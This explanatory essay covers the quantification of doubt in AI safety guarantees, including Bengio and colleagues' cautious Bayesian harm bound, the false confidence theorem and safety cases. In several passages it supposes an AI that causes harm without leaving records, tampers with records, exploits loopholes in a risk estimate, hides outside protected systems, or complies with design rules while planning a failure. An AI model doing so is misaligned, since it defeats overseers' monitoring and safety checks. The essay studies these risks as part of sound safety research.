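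The resulting guarantee can be a proof that the action never violates the specification in the world model, or an upper limit, such as a chance of at most 1% that a machine part overheats. The weakest kind is an estimate that would approach a correct limit if the computer ran for long enough. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the computer may still have missed some ways things could go wrong.

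Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone can provide a guarantee. People evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5, and verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and a level 4 model is one that engineers have proved agrees with the laws of physics. A level 9 verifier gives a valid upper limit on the probability of failure, but if it were used with a level 1 world model, that limit would apply to a simulator that nobody understands.

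A world model can list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting their behavior exactly, and the verifier can check them all. The driverless shuttle's model, for example, sets only a top speed for people and doesn't predict where they will walk. A wider range is more likely to include what people really do, but it also makes the verifier reject more harmless actions.

### Choosing a cautious theory

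*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, shows how to compute an upper bound on harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. It compares the problem to one faced by a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members average their forecasts of harm, the wrong forecasts may outweigh the correct one, but if they adopt the most pessimistic forecast, the true risk can't be higher.

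The program gives each theory a weight, which is the probability that the theory is true given the data so far. Each theory starts with a *prior* weight. After each observation, the program multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an AI proposes sending the shuttle across a car park one autumn morning, and the program has four theories about the surface. The numbers are invented.

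| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.01% |
| Damp | 9% | 0.1% |
| Wet leaves | 0.9% | 5% |
| Ice | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.12%, while the most pessimistic theory gives 60%. Bengio and colleagues' main rule can give a figure anywhere in this range, depending on a cut-off α that the user chooses. The program ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The harm bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps.

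| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dry, damp | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | Dry, damp, wet leaves | 5% |
| 0.04% | All four | 60% |

With a 5% cut-off, the bound is even lower than the average, and if there are wet leaves on the ground, it is 50 times too low.

Let δ be the highest chance the user will accept that misleading data make the bound too low. According to the theorem, if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. Suppose wet leaves is the true theory, its prior weight was 5%, and δ is 1%. Then α has to be below 0.05%, so a cut-off of 0.04% is small enough. With that cut-off, the bound is 60%, which is valid but 12 times the true chance of harm.

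The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's weight. Bengio and colleagues show that this number never rises on average, and compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from buying. Here it starts at 20, because the prior weight is 5%, and it would have to reach 2,000 for the weight to fall to 0.05%. If the chance of this ever happening were more than 1%, someone could buy the share at 20, wait to sell at 2,000 and expect a profit. So there is at least a 99% chance that the weight always stays above 0.05%. In that case, the program never drops the true theory, and the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true chance of harm.

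This works only if the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The user also has to know roughly what that weight is, although she doesn't know which theory is true. With four theories she can use the smallest prior weight to be safe, but an infinite list has prior weights arbitrarily close to zero, so no single cut-off is small enough for every theory.

The paper also has a simpler rule for observations that are independent draws from an unchanging source. The program picks the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, which here is ice, so the bound is again 60%. A theorem shows that this bound is never too low after enough data, but it doesn't give the amount needed. An AI whose actions affect what it observes next doesn't get independent draws, and Bengio and colleagues call assuming them unrealistic.

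### An exploding slot machine

To test these rules, Bengio and colleagues simulated a ten-armed slot machine that can explode. Each arm has a known string of ten digits, each zero or one, and the machine has a hidden string of the same kind. An arm's average payout is the number of places where both strings have a one, and actual payouts vary randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The AI prefers arms with high expected payouts, which are also more likely to cause an explosion, so its goal conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

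A game lasts at most 25 turns. Before each turn, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold, and if it blocks them all, the game ends. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each type of guardrail. One averaged over the theories, others used the two cautious rules, and one had direct access to the hidden string.

With a threshold of 10%, the AI often died even with the cheating guardrail. An AI that takes a 10% risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying, so a limit on the harm from each action doesn't limit the total harm very much if there are many actions.

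With α close to 0, the main cautious rule blocked almost everything, so the AI rarely died but also earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the AI often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and lower earnings. The simpler rule was also very conservative, even though the game doesn't meet that rule's conditions.

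There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, each with the same prior weight. By the theorem, a cut-off of one in 10,000 gives a bound that is high enough at least 90% of the time. At one in 1,000, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. In the simulations, the bound at larger cut-offs was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large cut-off usually gave a bound that was too low, so a good overall success rate can hide failures on the actions the guardrail is meant to stop.

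The bound's most important condition, that the true string is among the 1,024 candidates, always held in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows how useful the bound is when that condition holds, but not what happens when it fails.

### Doubts the bound leaves out

The bound accounts for the program's uncertainty about which of its theories is true. It can also allow for vague instructions. If people tell an AI not to "harm" anyone, the program can assign weights to several readings of the word. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee.

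But the program can't allow for a theory that isn't on its list. None of the four theories about the car park includes a child behind a parked van. If the true theory is missing, more data will usually push the weight towards whichever theory fits best, and the program may become almost certain of a false one. That theory may predict ordinary mornings very well and still be badly wrong about rare accidents. Adding "something else" to the list wouldn't solve this, because the program can only update the weight of a theory that makes definite predictions.

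The record of past harm can also mislead the program. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much there is. If an AI then finds a way to cause harm without leaving a record, the wrong theory will fit the data better. With a small enough α, the program keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the AI has a chance of avoiding the first instance of tampering.

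The theorem also assumes that the program calculates the weights exactly, which usually takes far too much computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, which make mistakes and which attackers can fool. They leave open how to prevent the AI that proposes the actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

A reader has to add these doubts herself. Suppose a verifier reports that an AI has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster during a year of use. She has a 1% doubt that the conditions behind this figure hold, and thinks there would be a 1% chance of disaster if they didn't. Her estimate is then at most

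0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-4

or about one in 10,000. If she assumes the worst, that disaster is certain when the conditions fail, it is about 1%.

The user also has to check δ, which people may forget when they quote a bound. If δ is 1%, there may be a 1% chance that misleading data make the bound too low, even if every condition holds. To support a claim of one in a million, δ would have to be about one in a million. The cut-off α would then have to be 10,000 times smaller than for a δ of 1%, and the guardrail would probably block even more harmless actions. She can choose δ, but no setting in the program reduces her doubt about whether its conditions hold.

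Dalrymple and colleagues deal with part of this doubt in a footnote. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound depends on the value of ε, which someone still has to justify. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

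Verifying only a short stretch at a time can keep n small. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the system stays in a state from which the cautious controller can bring it back to safety. With ε at one in 1,000, two steps are safe with at least 99.8% probability. But 500 two-step checks still cover 1,000 steps, so the overall guarantee improves only if new observations make the model more reliable along the way.

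### How poor data can make a risk look small

Satellite operators have a version of this problem. They track objects in orbit, estimate how close two of them will pass and calculate the probability of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the strange fact that, beyond a certain point, the calculated probability falls as the tracking data become less accurate.

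Suppose the two objects have a combined radius of R metres, and the error in their estimated positions has a typical size of S metres in each direction. The calculated probability of a collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, where it equals 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). The table shows this maximum for a combined radius of 5 metres.

| Typical error | Highest collision probability the operator can calculate |
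|---|---|
| 5 metres | 39% |
| 50 metres | 0.5% |
| 170 metres | 0.04% |
| 1 kilometre | 0.001% |

With a position error of 50 metres, the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. The errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead. Worse data spread the probability over more possible positions, nearly all of which are misses, so the calculated chance of safety rises even though the satellites are no safer.

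Even a low alarm threshold can miss collisions. A NASA team treats a calculated collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. In Balch and colleagues' simplified model, this threshold catches about 91% of head-on collisions if the error is 50 metres and 65% if it is 100 metres. Above about 170 metres it catches none, because the calculated probability can never reach the threshold.

Balch and colleagues derive a general result from this, the *false confidence theorem*. It applies to methods that spread probability over a continuous range of values, such as positions. For any confidence level below 100%, say 99%, and any frequency below 100%, say 95%, there is always some false statement to which the method will assign at least 99% confidence at least 95% of the time. One such statement is that the true value lies outside a very small region drawn around it. The method can put only a little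 probability on a region that small, so it will put nearly all of it on the false statement.

The theorem shows that such false statements exist, but not that "this system is safe" is one of them. Many are unimportant, such as the statement that a satellite is not within a millimetre of its actual position. Balch and colleagues agree that people have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. This does not support their conclusion that probability is the wrong tool for uncertainty about a fixed fact.

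A defender of the satellite calculation can say that the low figure is correct on average. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that the standard method in effect treats all positions as equally likely before any data arrive. If that assumption were accurate, only about one in 200 apparent direct hits would be real with a tracking error of 50 metres. But the figure is low because the operator lacks information, so it isn't evidence of safety. The operator could also track the satellites more accurately before deciding.

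The theorem doesn't apply directly to a list of separate theories, but the same thing can happen there. Suppose 1,000 theories fit the data equally well, and a plan is disastrous under one of them and harmless under the rest. Averaging gives a 0.1% chance of disaster. If researchers then collect data that rule out 990 of the harmless theories, the average rises a hundredfold, to 10%. With a cut-off below 0.1%, Bengio and colleagues' cautious rule would have given 100% from the start.

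Balch and colleagues recommend a similar rule for satellites. The operator draws a region of uncertainty around each satellite and moves one of them if the regions overlap. Less accurate data make the regions larger, so the operator has to move satellites more often. The rule limits the share of collisions she misses, but she may waste a lot of fuel, just as the cautious guardrail blocked most of the slot machine's arms.

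### Whether anyone can build the world model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees about AI in the physical world are not possible for now, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used a proof tool on the software that landed the rover Perseverance on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

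Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would take a physical simulation of an entire human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such a model would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

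This is a strong objection to the ambitious example, but Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is much more feasible because it only requires comparing sequences with a list, not simulating a body, though it gives no protection against a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

Dickson would find the claims much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks they are promising failure rates of zero. That is unfair to the 2024 paper, which explicitly allows upper limits on probability. Ammann answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without including the exact temperature or every detail of the starting conditions. She mentions a robot that learned table tennis entirely in simulation. The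 contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the designers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most human players.

Her reply shows that useful models can be simple. But someone still has to show that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and nobody had proved a limit on the error of the robot's springs. Ammann suggests monitors that switch to a backup when observations depart from the model. These help if the first departure is small, but they switch too late if the first sign of a mistake is the catastrophe itself.

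Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Dickson that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He pointed to the world's five million bridges, which engineers build with confidence using rules and models whose limits they understand. Engineers could write these rules in a proof assistant such as Lean, and an AI that designs a bridge could then supply a proof that it has followed them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or its owners.

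The history of bridges partly supports him. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But people know this because they counted collapses. Another participant objected that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. He thought he could easily follow all of them and still design a bridge that would collapse. An AI with bad goals could do the same, and its proof of compliance would be correct.

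Omohundro agreed that today's rules wouldn't stop a powerful adversary, and sees this as the reason for stricter proofs. His example was the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. Someone asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but impossible at the level of basic physics. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent physical failures but can put limits on how likely the failures are and how much damage they do.

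He also made clear that his main aim is narrower than Dickson assumed. He wants software, hardware and institutions that hostile AIs can't exploit, rather than proofs about which DNA is safe or what a huge neural network will do. His case for this narrower aim is much stronger, because engineers design these systems and can make them easy to verify. This approach would still not cover an AI that hides outside the protected systems, a possibility Omohundro called "potentially huge".

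Omohundro and Dickson disagree most about how much AI will help. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification, which he considered harder. So AI's later success with proofs doesn't settle their disagreement.

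The approach has had few practical tests so far. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, and others have funded projects to develop it. Early in 2025, one supporter described these projects as the tests of the approach and agreed with critics that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. The supporter also said that no researcher they knew of had promised major results for 2024, and that several wanted to clarify the ideas first and wait for better AI tools.

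Bengio and three of his co-authors are also affiliated with LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. The version of their paper that names LawZero still lists six open problems. Five are dealing with the errors of neural networks, limiting how overcautious the bound is, calculating the weights quickly enough, finding the cautious theory quickly enough, and turning everyday language about harm into something a program can use. The sixth is computing a bound from partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong when they face a risky decision. With a solution to this last problem, a bound might no longer depend on the list including a theory that is right about the whole world.

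## Ways to make the remaining doubt smaller

Ord and colleagues accept that a new argument can't remove all doubt about a safety claim, because it may be flawed too. But it can reduce the doubt. Suppose the safety team adds a second argument to the AI report, and each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. The team loses its grounds for calling the system safe only if both are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of that is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the chance is 0.1%.

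A *common cause* is a mistake that makes several apparently separate arguments fail together. For instance, two arguments about an AI might rely on the same wrong world model or on test results from the same faulty software.

An unsafe system is itself a common cause of flaws, because every argument that it is safe must be flawed. Suppose a million systems each have one safety argument, 10,000 of these arguments are flawed, and 10 of the systems are unsafe. All 10 unsafe systems are among the 10,000 with flawed arguments, so a system with a flawed argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. Now suppose each system gets a second argument, and only 100 systems have flaws in both. Those 100 must include the 10 unsafe systems, so a system with two flawed arguments has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the overall risk is still 10 in a million.

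A second argument lowers the risk only if an unsafe system would usually fail to get a convincing one. In the earlier illustration, reviewers approved 1% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. If 10% of systems were unsafe to begin with, an approved system had a 0.12% chance of being unsafe, or about one in 810. Suppose a second team with the same record reviews a separate argument for each approved system. If the second team's mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance falls to about one in 73,000. If the second team approves a tenth of the unsafe systems that got past the first, instead of a hundredth, the chance is about one in 7,300.

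### Two arguments for one reactor

Engineers call an argument that supports one claim in two or more different ways a multi-legged argument. The nuclear industry has used such arguments for years. For example, the safety case for Sizewell B's shutdown software had two legs. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to work out how much confidence a second leg adds.

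They begin with a single leg based on testing. If software handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming the tests are representative of real use. If she has a 1% doubt about that assumption, and assumes the worst if it is false, her doubt about the claim roughly doubles, to 2%. More tests of the same kind can't bring her doubt below 1%, because they only reduce the doubt that comes from having too few tests.

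A second leg with a different assumption can reduce the rest. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, each leg would give 90% confidence if its assumption were certainly true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. The result with two depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
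|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing. The figures do not exceed 90% because the calculation cautiously treats two sound legs as no better than one.

Combining legs of different kinds can reduce the doubt further. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine the testing leg with a proof that the software meets its specification, and give the specification a 10% chance of being wrong. The proof alone supports 90% confidence and the tests alone 81%. Together they support 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent. But Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to assume independence. An engineer who discovers that her tests were unrepresentative has learned that she doesn't understand the system well, so she should also trust her specification less.

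### Three layers against a black hole

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) is probably the most careful use of several arguments to assess a catastrophic risk. It examines whether black holes made at the LHC could consume the Earth, and it orders its arguments so that each matters only if the ones before it have failed.

The argument begins with the standard view that a microscopic black hole would vanish within about 10^-27 seconds of forming. Stephen Hawking's original derivation of this decay used some doubtful assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. The decay also follows from a general quantum principle that a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it.

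If this is wrong and the black holes last, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years. Most would start out with an electric charge, which would make them slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both still exist, so the danger is limited to black holes that lose their charge but don't decay. Giddings and Mangano point out that losing charge and decaying rest on similar quantum principles, so it is very hard to construct a theory in which one happens without the other.

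Giddings and Mangano spend most of the paper supposing that this odd combination occurs anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside. Black holes can form at the LHC only if gravity is much stronger than usual at very short range, and their growth would depend on the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. If that distance is below 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer to do serious damage than the solar system has left. If it is above 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Both results are cautious because Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the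 slowest possible growth in the stars.

Two arguments are usually weaker together when they share a principle, but here the sharing helps. If the quantum principles behind both processes are wrong, the black holes neither decay nor lose their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun counts as evidence again. A disaster would require the principles to fail for decay but hold for the loss of charge. The white dwarfs, like the supernovae in the strangelet bound, avoid the selection effect that undermined the first bound on vacuum decay.

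Ord and colleagues, who otherwise criticise the LHC's safety report, praise this structure because each layer covers part of the doubt that the previous one leaves. The structure doesn't protect against a mistake that affects all the layers. Suppose a reader gives a one in 100 chance that the black holes lose their charge if they don't decay, and a one in 100 chance that the calculation about growth and stars is wrong if they do lose it. If she also gives a one in 1,000 chance that they don't decay, the chance that all three layers fail is one in 10 million. If she then adds a one in a million chance of an error that undermines all the layers at once, that error accounts for most of her doubt. All the layers are about black holes, so they offer no protection against a danger that nobody has thought of.

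### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller mathematical model of an argument with two legs, testing and proof. The claim is again that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg relies on an *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether the system responded correctly in each test, and the proof leg relies on the specification. The oracle and the specification may each be wrong, and their errors may be related, since people often write both from the same understanding of the system.

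In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but an engineer who multiplied the two doubts would have expected 1.4%.

The remaining doubt can depend heavily on whether the oracle tends to be wrong when the specification is wrong. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes both its tests and its proof. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, it is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much. An engineer who knows only how reliable the oracle and the specification are separately can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

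Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second piece of good news does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each leg of the argument raises confidence on its own. But if an engineer has already seen the tests, hearing about the proof should increase her doubt almost ninetyfold.

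In this example, she thinks a program written to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of being entirely free of faults, so an attempt to prove it correct should almost always fail. But under the model's assumptions, any program will pass if the specification is wrong. When the program does pass, she therefore has to take seriously the possibility that the specification is wrong, and her doubt about it rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The clean tests can't reassure her, because a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle in this example.

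In another case, the tests alone raise confidence from 59% to 71%, but they raise it only from 67.018% to 67.025% when the engineer already has the proof.

Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching many combinations of numbers, and they concede that some of the beliefs involved look unrealistic. They take no position on whether real experts ever hold beliefs that produce the effect. The assumption that a wrong specification lets everything pass is also deliberately pessimistic. Still, the reasoning behind the effect is sound and applies to AI. If evaluators expect a powerful model to show a dangerous ability and it shows none, they should become less worried about the model and more suspicious of the evaluation.

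### Checking the argument that already exists

Checking can take a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety system on the RER railway in Paris that had about 20,000 lines of code and took 100 person-years of work for safety assurance alone. A company therefore has to choose which part of the doubt to work on.

Suppose the AI report has a 2% chance of a mistake in its calculation and, independently, a 5% chance of a flaw anywhere else, such as in the specification or the world model. The chance that it has at least one flaw is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The table compares some ways to reduce it.

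| What the company does | Doubt about the calculation | Doubt about the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| A second team redoes the calculation and catches nine mistakes in ten | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| A perfect program checks every step of a proof | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Reviewers halve the other doubt and leave the calculation alone | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Even a perfect proof checker removes less than a third of the doubt here, and real checkers have had bugs. Machine checking helps far more when the calculation is so long that a mistake in it is the main worry, as in a proof with billions of steps. It can also help indirectly, because whoever writes a proof for a computer has to state each assumption explicitly, which makes it easier for a reviewer to notice a false one.

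Ord and colleagues consider *replication*, in which other people independently repeat the work, the most effective way to remove many errors. How much doubt it removes depends on what they repeat. If they only recalculate the answer from the same world model, they can find slips in the calculation but will reproduce any mistake in the model. Starting from a different theory and building their own model can also reduce doubt about the original theory and model.

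Replication may leave more doubt than people expect. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that, for over a century, physicists overestimated how accurately they had measured physical constants such as the speed of light and the charge on the electron. This happened even though rivals around the world were repeating one another's work. Replication may leave still more doubt about an AI safety argument, because we understand how an advanced AI will behave far less well than physicists understand those constants.

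### Opposed teams

People who want a system to be safe may unknowingly choose a model that makes it look safe, and opponents of the system may do the reverse. To counter this bias, Ord and colleagues recommend a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero, in which a blue team tries to estimate the risk objectively while a red team tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their own.

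Opposed teams can reduce doubt about the specification and the world model, which a proof checker can't do. But they will miss any objection that occurs to neither team. The physicists who reviewed RHIC tried hard to imagine disasters, yet the selection effect in one of their bounds went unnoticed for five years.

Ord and colleagues think methods like these could in many cases reduce the probability of error "by several orders of magnitude". They give no data for this estimate, which seems optimistic. The probability of error could fall from 1% to 0.001% only if the chance that everyone involved has the same blind spot were below one in 100,000. People who trained in the same field and read the same papers are unlikely to be that independent. A tenfold reduction seems more plausible.

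### Small accidents and early warnings

A model that estimates the risk of a catastrophe may also predict smaller, more frequent events. Ord and colleagues recommend checking those predictions, because nobody can test the catastrophe estimate itself by waiting for catastrophes.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers estimate that it will hit someone once in 100 million stops. Their model also predicts that it will stop within half a metre of a person once in 10,000 stops. In the first 10,000 stops, it comes that close five times. If the model were right, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. The company now has good reason to distrust the figure of one in 100 million, before anyone has been hurt.

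This method reduces doubt about the world model if large accidents develop in the same way as small ones. A record of near misses at the usual stops wouldn't reveal the danger of a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The method doesn't help with colliders, because no one knows of a smaller accident that resembles the destruction of the Earth. AI falls in between. Developers can count how often a system breaks minor rules and compare the count with their predictions. But a system might follow minor rules and still do something disastrous when it gets an opportunity it never had in testing.

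Developers can also watch the argument's assumptions after they release a system. This can catch changes that no review before the release could have found, such as staff who learn to sprint in front of the shuttle. Barrett and colleagues show how hard it is when the danger is unknown. They examine part of a safety case for the claim that an AI poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a system for an attack that nobody has invented yet. The safety case therefore relies on noticing the first such attack and taking the AI offline within seven days. It adds that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than a billion dollars of damage in the seven days after its detection. (The details are hypothetical.)

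Barrett and colleagues object to this plan because past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and because executives under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the shutdown procedure. The historical record doesn't help with late detection, because it includes damage only from the day somebody noticed the attack.

To decide whether the doubt about detection is acceptable, the developer would have to estimate how much damage an undetected attack could do. That is hard to estimate because nobody can foresee the attack, which is why the developer is relying on detection. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Resilience would reduce the harm if the argument is flawed, but it would not make a flaw less likely.

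### Writing the objections down

A safety case can at least show its readers where the doubts are. Engineers have long written safety cases in other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) observes that the debate about how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is still young.

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which the evidence supports specific claims that logically imply the main claim. Then people look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and try to answer them. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and judges whether they are small enough to accept.

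There are three types of defeater. Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that nobody in the park moves faster than 3 metres per second, and cites a week of speed measurements. A video of someone running at 6 metres per second would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it contradicts the claim directly. A fault in the measuring device would be an *undermining* defeater, because it discredits the evidence. If the device worked but the staff were on holiday that week, that would be an *undercutting* defeater, because the measurements would be correct but wouldn't support a claim about ordinary days.

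If nobody can settle whether a defeater is right, the method marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. A developer therefore can't hide one serious open question behind a large number of well-supported claims.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes basing confidence on how many defeaters (objections to the argument) people have dealt with and how serious they were. Later readers can use the record to see which objections the developer considered and how it answered them, but the number is less informative. A hundred answered objections may mean that people searched thoroughly, or that they raised a hundred easy ones. Either way, the list contains only objections that somebody thought of. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist to widen the search, which suggests, among other things, including at least one threat absent from the published literature.

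Developers must also decide which objections to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues add the probability that an objection is right to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then divide by the effort required. Late detection of an attack scores 1.38 and executives ignoring the shutdown procedure scores 0.85, so the developer should look at detection first. Adding the two quantities seems questionable, because an objection that is very likely to be right but hardly matters could get a high score. Multiplying them would avoid this and give the same order here.

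### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tested the part of the case about the seven-day limit with invented but moderate-looking numbers. They assigned 60%, 90% and 80% confidence to the three main claims, and gave figures for the four supporting assumptions too. Multiplying all seven gave 20% confidence in the whole. Subtracting the combined doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95%, each of the seven would need about 99.3%, and this is only a small fragment of a full safety case.

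Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute size of such results and recommend them only for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues report a stronger criticism by Graydon and Holloway, who examined methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Advocates had usually illustrated the methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases, and some of the methods gave implausible results.

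Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this criticism shouldn't apply to their method, because they calculate a number only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and because their calculation is cautious. This protects against giving a high score to an obviously bad argument. But the method still hasn't been validated, since nobody has shown that cases scoring 95% are right more often than cases scoring 80%. The reviewers may also be mistaken in judging an argument sound.

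Many people who write safety cases for a living are sceptical of numerical methods too. Of 19 who were interviewed, 13 had a negative view of them and only one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone can reliably reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single figure.

Comparisons are a more promising use, for example when a developer is choosing which test to run next. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much new evidence E2 adds to a claim C when the developer already has evidence E1:

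P(C | E1, E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | E1)

New evidence adds most when it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if the claim is false. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a system lacks some dangerous ability, and a system without the ability would pass a further test 99% of the time. If the test is very different from earlier ones, a system with the ability might pass only 10% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence to 98.9%. If the test has nearly the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, a dangerous system that passed those might pass this one 90% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence only to 90.8%. These figures are guesses, but the developer can tell which test is better without knowing the exact ones.

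Barrett and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities with language models instead of a panel of human experts. They value this approach because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can be wrong in the same way every time. Language models learn from much the same text, so when several of them agree, the shared text may be the reason.

### Reviewers from outside

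Barrett and colleagues argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They want people inside the company to challenge the safety case, and they also want outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit task is to find flaws in it. They suggest that a decision-maker should trust agreement among reviewers more if the reviewers have different incentives. A company's employees and its paid consultants may both benefit from a release, whereas a regulator may not.

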